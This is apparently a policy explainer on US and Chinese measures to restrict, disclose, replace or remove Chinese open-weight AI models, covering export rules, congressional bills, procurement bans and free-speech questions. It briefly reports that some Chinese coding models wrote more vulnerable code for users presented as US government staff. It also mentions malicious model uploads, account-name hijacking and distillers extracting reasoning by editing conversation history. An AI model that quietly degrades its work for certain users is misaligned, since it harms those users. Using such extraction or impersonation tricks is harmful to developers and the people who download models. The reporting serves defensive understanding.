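The list matters more when something goes back to Zhipu. A company that uses the model on Zhipu's servers might send Zhipu unpublished source code or technical plans, which could count as an export and need a licence. Sending Zhipu a private improvement to its model could raise the same problem. The export rules usually don't cover information that anyone can read, so an American researcher can publish a study of GLM-5.3 even if Zhipu's engineers learn from it.

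The Entity List is also different from the Treasury Department's strictest sanctions, which prohibit almost all dealings with a person or company, including payments. A bank or government contractor may still choose to avoid Zhipu's models, or other rules may require it to. The Commerce Department based its decision on the company's links to the military, not on a test of its models. The decision came more than a year and a half before GLM-5.3 existed, and it does not stop a criminal from downloading the model.

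## Proposals in Washington and Beijing to restrict or replace Chinese open models

The Entity List does not bar Americans from downloading Zhipu's models, so officials who want American companies to stop using Chinese AI need other measures. By early December 2026, members of Congress and the Trump administration had proposed several, most of them still far from becoming law. Officials in Beijing had discussed keeping China's best models within the country.

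### What the House chairmen recommend

Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen who investigated Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor, published their recommendations in November. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security, they want the United States to build an alternative to Chinese models, find out which models are running, share threat information, punish illicit distillation and set lasting rules with allies. Smalley reports that they would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

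The recommendations are not binding, and both chairmen will soon lose their posts. The next House will have at least 259 Democrats and 173 Republicans, and the next Senate will have 56 Democrats and 44 Republicans (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Democrats will choose the committee chairs from January, and bills that have not passed by then will lapse. Limits on federal use may survive the change, because a bipartisan House committee proposed in 2025 that federal agencies and contractors stop buying Chinese models (Gizmodo, *U.S. House Panel Says China’s DeepSeek AI Is a ‘Profound Threat’*).

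Sharing threat information could help against malicious uploads from any country if the information included the hashes of harmful files. Cornelißen found one of Düzgün's malicious files on Ollama using only a published hash.

Representative Bill Huizenga has proposed penalties for distillation in the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) describes a draft under which the government would identify Chinese and Russian organisations that improperly copy American models' answers. It would then consider adding them to the Entity List or imposing sanctions under a 1977 emergency-powers law. Sanctions would affect American users more than Entity List restrictions because they would cut off payments for licences and hosted services.

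American labs can also make distillation harder themselves. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports that Anthropic introduced a safeguard in October that restricts users' ability to alter a conversation's history, a technique distillers had used to extract Claude's reasoning.

### The status of each measure

The 2026 appropriations act gave NIST $10 million to evaluate Chinese frontier models and estimate how far they trail American ones, according to The Star's *US lawmakers move to mandate first comprehensive review of China’s AI capabilities* (2026).

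The annual defence bill is the closest to passing. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) approved its version on June 16, the House passed its own on July 22, and negotiators released a combined text on December 8. *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), citing a Bloomberg report, says the bill now includes three measures to limit exports of chips and chipmaking machines. The measures have bipartisan support, and Congress was on track to pass them within days.

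One of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, would give Congress oversight of advanced chip sales. It would also write into law some security requirements the Commerce Department had set for exports of Nvidia's H200 chip, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026). None of the chip measures would stop an American from downloading Qwen. They could slow the training of new Chinese models, though a chip shortage may also push labs toward open releases.

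Under Representative Gabe Evans's Open-Source AI Leadership Act, the Commerce Department would look for barriers to the use of American open models and work with companies to remove them. It would also assess the risks of models from "foreign adversaries", including censorship and weak safeguards, and publish comparisons of their cost and performance with those of American models. The bill passed a House subcommittee on September 1, according to *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026).

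An editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (2026), described this as an advance by "the US Congress", but the full committee, the House and the Senate would still have to vote. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of those bills had reached the House floor by September 17.

| Measure | Main effect | Status |
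|---|---|---|
| NIST funding | Pays for tests of Chinese models | Law |
| Defence bill | Limits exports of chips and chipmaking machines | Final text out December 8, votes pending |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Opens the way to sanctions for distillation | Passed a House committee April 22 |
| Open-Source AI Leadership Act | Promotes American open models and compares them with Chinese ones | Passed a House subcommittee September 1 |
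| Disclosure plan | Makes companies name the Chinese models they use | Under discussion in the administration in November |
| House chairmen's recommendations | Include limits on federal and sensitive use | Not binding |
| General ban | Stops Americans from using Chinese models | No such law or rule as of mid-November |

The committee vote on Huizenga's bill is the last action that Congress Docket's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) records.

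### Barring Chinese models from government work

The US government can refuse to use Chinese models and require its contractors to do the same. The rule would have to cover use, since one that covered only purchases would miss most of the problem because agencies and contractors can download these models for free.

A 2018 law generally bars federal agencies from signing contracts with companies that rely on Huawei or ZTE equipment, even if the companies use it only for other customers. If Congress treated models the same way, a consultancy could lose its federal contracts for using Qwen to sort its own invoices. The House chairmen's proposal, as Smalley describes it, seems narrower and would apply only to the federal work itself. Zhou writes that Washington was already using procurement bans in October, so a government-wide rule would extend an existing approach.

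This option reduces the risk from hidden or slanted behaviour where it could do the most damage. Open Source For You cites a study by Booz Allen Hamilton, a large federal contractor, which found that Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when the prompt presented the user as part of the US government. Booz Allen said it had no proof that the flaws were intentional.

Defenders would need exemptions to test Chinese models and to investigate attacks when American providers refuse to help, as they did at Hugging Face. Contractors would have to check every tool they use, including products like Composer 2 whose origin the seller may not mention. The cost would fall disproportionately on small contractors, because large ones already employ people to do such checks.

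A procurement ban faces the fewest legal obstacles, since the government has wide freedom to choose what it buys. Huawei challenged the 2018 law in court and lost in 2020. The House chairmen and the earlier bipartisan committee support a ban. The main software trade group, the Business Software Alliance, wants organisations to keep their choice of models. Its chief executive, Espinel (2026), argues that governments should support responsible use of both open and closed models. Dille (2026) reports in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that the group was still arguing for this in December.

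### Making companies disclose their models

In November the Treasury Department and the White House science office discussed making companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Officials hoped to discourage use of the models without imposing new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing, according to *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Reuters could not tell whether the idea was gaining support or would lead to a formal rule.

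Airbnb would be one of the companies affected. It told Reuters that its AI work "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models" and that it uses only a few Chinese models, through American providers. A year earlier, its chief executive had said that the company relied "a lot" on Qwen. These statements could both be true, since Airbnb may have changed its mix of models or described its use in different ways. A disclosure rule that only required companies to name their models would not show how much Airbnb relies on Qwen.

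The "AI bill of materials" that the House chairmen want could be more useful if it were detailed enough. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) recommends that companies record each model's source, version, licence, file hashes, hosting location and owner, including for models they have trained further. A company that had installed the fake Privacy Filter could have used such a record to find every affected machine quickly, whereas a website notice saying "we use OpenAI models" would not have helped.

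Disclosure helps companies and customers know which models are in use and leaves them to decide what to do about it. It does little harm to defenders as long as the hashes and exact versions stay private, since publishing them could help an attacker choose a target. Small firms often depend on what a supplier tells them, so a disclosure rule would work better if it began with the companies that sell products containing models.

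American courts usually let the government require plain factual statements about a product, but in 2015 a federal appeals court struck down part of a rule that made companies say on their websites if they had not found their products to be free of "conflict minerals". The judges objected to making companies condemn their own products. A rule that only required companies to name a model and its developer would be more likely to survive in court, because that is closer to a plain fact. The government's case would be weaker if an official described the rule as a way to "name and shame".

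China's embassy told Reuters that it opposes turning trade and technology into political issues.

### A general ban on use

*The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which relays an Axios report of July 20, describes a U.S. administration looking for further ways to make Chinese models harder to use without necessarily banning them. The options included procurement limits, regulatory pressure and security warnings. The Commerce Department had also considered adding several Chinese labs to the Entity List in 2025.

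That article says a listing would effectively block American access to the labs' technology without a licence. This is wrong for open weights, as Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 showed. Banning the models would require a law or order that forbade Americans to run them. According to Zhou, the government had not listed any lab for distillation by October.

A ban would reduce American companies' dependence on Chinese developers and their exposure to anything harmful in the models' weights. It would do little against criminals, who would ignore it, or against attackers abroad. The House Committee on Homeland Security cites a series of break-ins at South Korean financial institutions in September and October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. An American ban would not have stopped the attacker from using that model, and it might have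 kept American banks from testing their defences with the same tool.

The cost to small firms depends on what they would use instead. Open Source For You lists prices of about $0.18 per million tokens for some Chinese services and roughly $4 for comparable American frontier models. At those prices, a startup that processes a billion tokens a month would pay about $180 for the Chinese service or $4,000 for the American one. But the startup might not need a frontier model, and an American open model should cost about as much to run as a Chinese one of similar size. Costs would rise most for companies that need abilities no American open model has.

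The TikTok cases show how a ban on Chinese models might fare in court. In 2020 federal judges blocked the first Trump administration from banning the app under emergency powers, partly because those powers do not extend to the exchange of informational materials. Peter Harrell's doubts about a ban on downloaded weights rest on a similar exemption. Congress later passed a law against TikTok, which the Supreme Court upheld in January 2025, largely because of the data the app collected on Americans. Congress could pass a law against Chinese models too, but a self-hosted copy of Qwen sends Alibaba no data, so the government would have to cite another danger, such as backdoors. No published test has documented a deliberate backdoor in these models.

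Lawyers also disagree about whether model weights are speech. EFF, a digital rights group, compares limits on AI models to the export controls on encryption that it challenged in the 1990s, when courts accepted that code can be speech. One article in Lawfare, a site on law and national security, argues that language models themselves have a strong claim to protection. If courts agreed, the government would have to show a compelling need and choose the least restrictive means. Another Lawfare article argues there is no general free-speech right to distribute weights.

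The comparison with encryption is imperfect because people can't read weights as they read source code, but researchers study weights and publish altered versions. The free-speech objection is stronger against a ban on publishing models than against a rule on which models companies may use to answer customers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told Open Source For You that free-speech law could be an obstacle and that a ban is impossible in practice because the weights are freely available online.

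Officials have criticised Chinese models without calling for a ban. A State Department spokesperson quoted in Slashdot's *Lawmakers Probe Growing Use of Chinese AI Models In US Companies* said the models "advance Beijing's narratives". Opponents of restrictions are better organised. Rigsby's *25 Tech Companies Urge U.S. Policymakers Not to Restrict Open-Weight AI Models* lists Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, IBM, Palantir and Hugging Face among the signatories of a July letter. Greenberg quotes the letter's warning against "premature restrictions on open models".

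In the letter, published as Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the companies admit that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them and that altered versions are hard to trace, but they argue that defenders need capable models too. Several of them would lose business under a ban. Nvidia, for example, sells the processors that companies need to host models themselves, and is buying Hugging Face. The Atlantic Council, another think tank, also argued against a categorical ban, under the heading "Regulate conduct, not code", but accepts that the security and provenance of particular Chinese models deserve debate.

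### Removing models from repositories

The US government could try ordering Hugging Face to take down Chinese models instead of restricting the people who use them. The company could remove the official accounts of Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu in an afternoon. Finding everything built on their models would take far longer, because uploaders who wanted to keep their derivatives online could leave the base_model tag blank.

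Removing Chinese models from Hugging Face would make them less convenient and so reduce casual use, but it would also create new security problems. Hugging Face would have to reserve the old account names permanently to prevent the kind of attack that Saraf and Balassiano demonstrated. People who still wanted Qwen would search for copies under other names, and attackers already imitate Qwen even though the real one is easy to find.

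Users would also find it harder to identify a genuine copy. At present they can compare a volunteer's file with Alibaba's official release on the same site. After a removal, they would have to rely on ModelScope or saved hashes. Defenders would lose access to models they need to study, unless the order allowed for research. Large companies could keep private copies, but small firms and students would have more trouble because they tend to download a model when they need it.

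The free-speech objection is strongest against a removal order, because it would stop Americans from publishing their own altered models and others from receiving them. It would also affect developers around the world who use Hugging Face. None of the July options Axios described was a removal order, and the two bills aimed at models, as their sponsors describe them, do not require one.

### Paying for American open models

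The proposal with the broadest support is to give companies better American models to download. The House chairmen listed an American alternative first among their recommendations. Revell (2026), in *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that more American open models were key to competing. Two senior House Republicans have urged President Trump to support low-cost American models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

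Few of these appeals explain who would pay. The steps Evans's office lists for the Open-Source AI Leadership Act are studies, coordination and new policies, with no money to train a model. A public programme could pay for computing time, fund a lab directly or promise to buy services that run on an American open model. It would have to continue for years, because a model that matched Kimi K3 at its release would fall behind within months. Espinel suggests a cheaper investment in shared tools and datasets for testing open models, which would help people check both American and Chinese models.

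Funding American open models would reduce dependence on Chinese ones without taking a tool away from anyone, so defenders and small firms would pay only through taxes. It raises no serious free-speech problem, though Congress would have to approve the money. Its drawback is that anyone, including criminals and the Chinese military, could download and use a strong American open model. The government could require tests before release, like those British and American testers ran on Kimi K3 before its weights came out.

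Eligibility would also be hard to define. Evans's bill would favour models that Americans develop and make available, and exclude those from covered countries or companies those countries control. Nvidia's copy of GLM-5.2 would presumably be excluded, since Zhipu developed the model. A product like Composer 2 is harder to classify, because an American company did most of the training but started from a Chinese base model. Many large American open models are adaptations of Chinese ones, and if these don't count, the United States has few large open models to promote.

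In an editorial, the Global Times portrays the bill as a sign of Washington's anxiety about China's rise and says it turns technology into a geopolitical battleground. Geopolitics has also shaped Chinese open models, through subsidies and official plans. Developers nonetheless adopted Qwen because it suited their work, and a patriotic label would not make them switch.

### How well American models could replace Chinese ones

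OpenAI's gpt-oss models, Nvidia's Nemotron, Google's Gemma and Meta's older Llama models already cover many ordinary tasks, such as summarising phone calls or sorting support requests. Most companies could probably switch to them for such work after some testing.

Smaller American models have an advantage for firms with little hardware. At four bits per weight, gpt-oss-120b takes up about 60 gigabytes and GLM-5.2 about 375, so gpt-oss-120b can run on far fewer processors.

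Substitutes for Chinese open models are weakest for companies such as Cursor when they need the most capable model they can modify. The House committees concluded that the United States lacks an open-weight model that competes on both price and performance.

American companies have stronger models but sell them as hosted services. If OpenAI or Anthropic published a model only slightly behind its best, the shortage of strong American open models would largely disappear, but the company would be giving away what its customers pay for. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) describes the current choice as between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. This is accurate for demanding work but overstated for simple work, since gpt-oss and Gemma can do that cheaply too.

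### Beijing's support for open models and its talks on limiting them

China's government has promoted open models as a way to gain influence abroad. The House Committee on Homeland Security says that China's cabinet, the State Council, called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The committee also quotes researchers at a state academy who described a strategy of combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", which would make it hard for users to leave. The strategy they described is not official policy, but it is close to what the House chairmen fear.

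In the summer of 2026, Chinese officials also considered limiting foreign access to China's own models. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report of July 8 carried by The Straits Times, says that the Ministry of Commerce had led meetings over the previous month with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, where participants discussed limits on the most advanced models, both closed and open. Officials also discussed treating leaks or theft of AI technology as a national security offence and restricting who could invest in AI start-ups. Reuters relied on three unnamed sources, two of whom said the limits might apply only to future models. It could not establish whether or when any limits would take effect.

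In a discussion in May, Chinese legal experts proposed one way such limits could work. Developers would only have to register basic open-source tools, while more advanced technology would need a security review. The most sensitive frontier models would stay private or be available only in China. A journal of China's highest court published a summary, which gives the proposal some standing but does not make it law.

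Beijing's reasons resemble Washington's. Two of Reuters' sources said Chinese officials were deeply worried that the United States might use Anthropic's Mythos against Chinese software. China had also acted to keep AI companies and technology at home. In April it ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders, and in June it tightened its rules on overseas deals.

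Chinese labs' later actions suggest that no strict limit was in force during the summer. Moonshot went ahead with its plan to publish Kimi K3's weights, and Zhipu, which had attended the meetings, released GLM-5.3 a few weeks later. If Beijing had wanted to keep one open model within China because of its hacking ability, GLM-5.3 would have been an obvious choice.

Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed in November, but there is no public evidence that the Chinese government ordered this, and Alibaba had commercial reasons to do it. A company that has won users with free models can earn more by charging for its best one, as OpenAI does. Alibaba had already moved in this direction by giving its largest Qwen3.8 model a tighter licence. Whatever the reason, American companies cannot host Qwen4-Max themselves.

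Beijing could pursue both of its aims by letting labs publish small and older models while keeping the strongest ones private. Small models account for most downloads, so Chinese developers would keep much of their reach. The restriction would first affect companies like Cursor that build on the largest models.

### What a cut-off would do to Hugging Face

If Beijing banned the export of new frontier weights, the models already on Hugging Face would still work, and developers outside China could keep improving them. But companies would move to American or European models as their needs grew. Attackers could also upload malicious files labeled as leaked Chinese models, which would attract downloads, and users would have no official release to compare them with.

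If Beijing also made labs delete their existing pages, Hugging Face would still host the many copies volunteers had made, but users would lose the official accounts they now use to identify genuine files.

Washington could disrupt Hugging Face more quickly because the company is American. Strict Treasury sanctions on Alibaba would probably force Hugging Face to close Alibaba's account, even if no law mentioned Qwen. GitHub, also American, restricted accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea in 2019 to comply with sanctions. Nvidia's promise to support every model builder would not override sanctions on Alibaba. If sanctions also covered the other large Chinese labs, Hugging Face could lose much of its traffic.

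Developers outside the United States could readily use ModelScope instead. Chinese labs would publish there, and Americans could still reach the site unless Washington blocked it too. Security researchers who now scan one main site would have to scan two. Developers could no longer compare a Chinese lab's file on one site with the lab's copy on the other.

Users of hosted models can lose access much faster. In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Fable and Mythos. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. A company that has saved an open model's weights can keep using the model, but it should also save the hash and the licence, because it may not be able to check them on the official page later.
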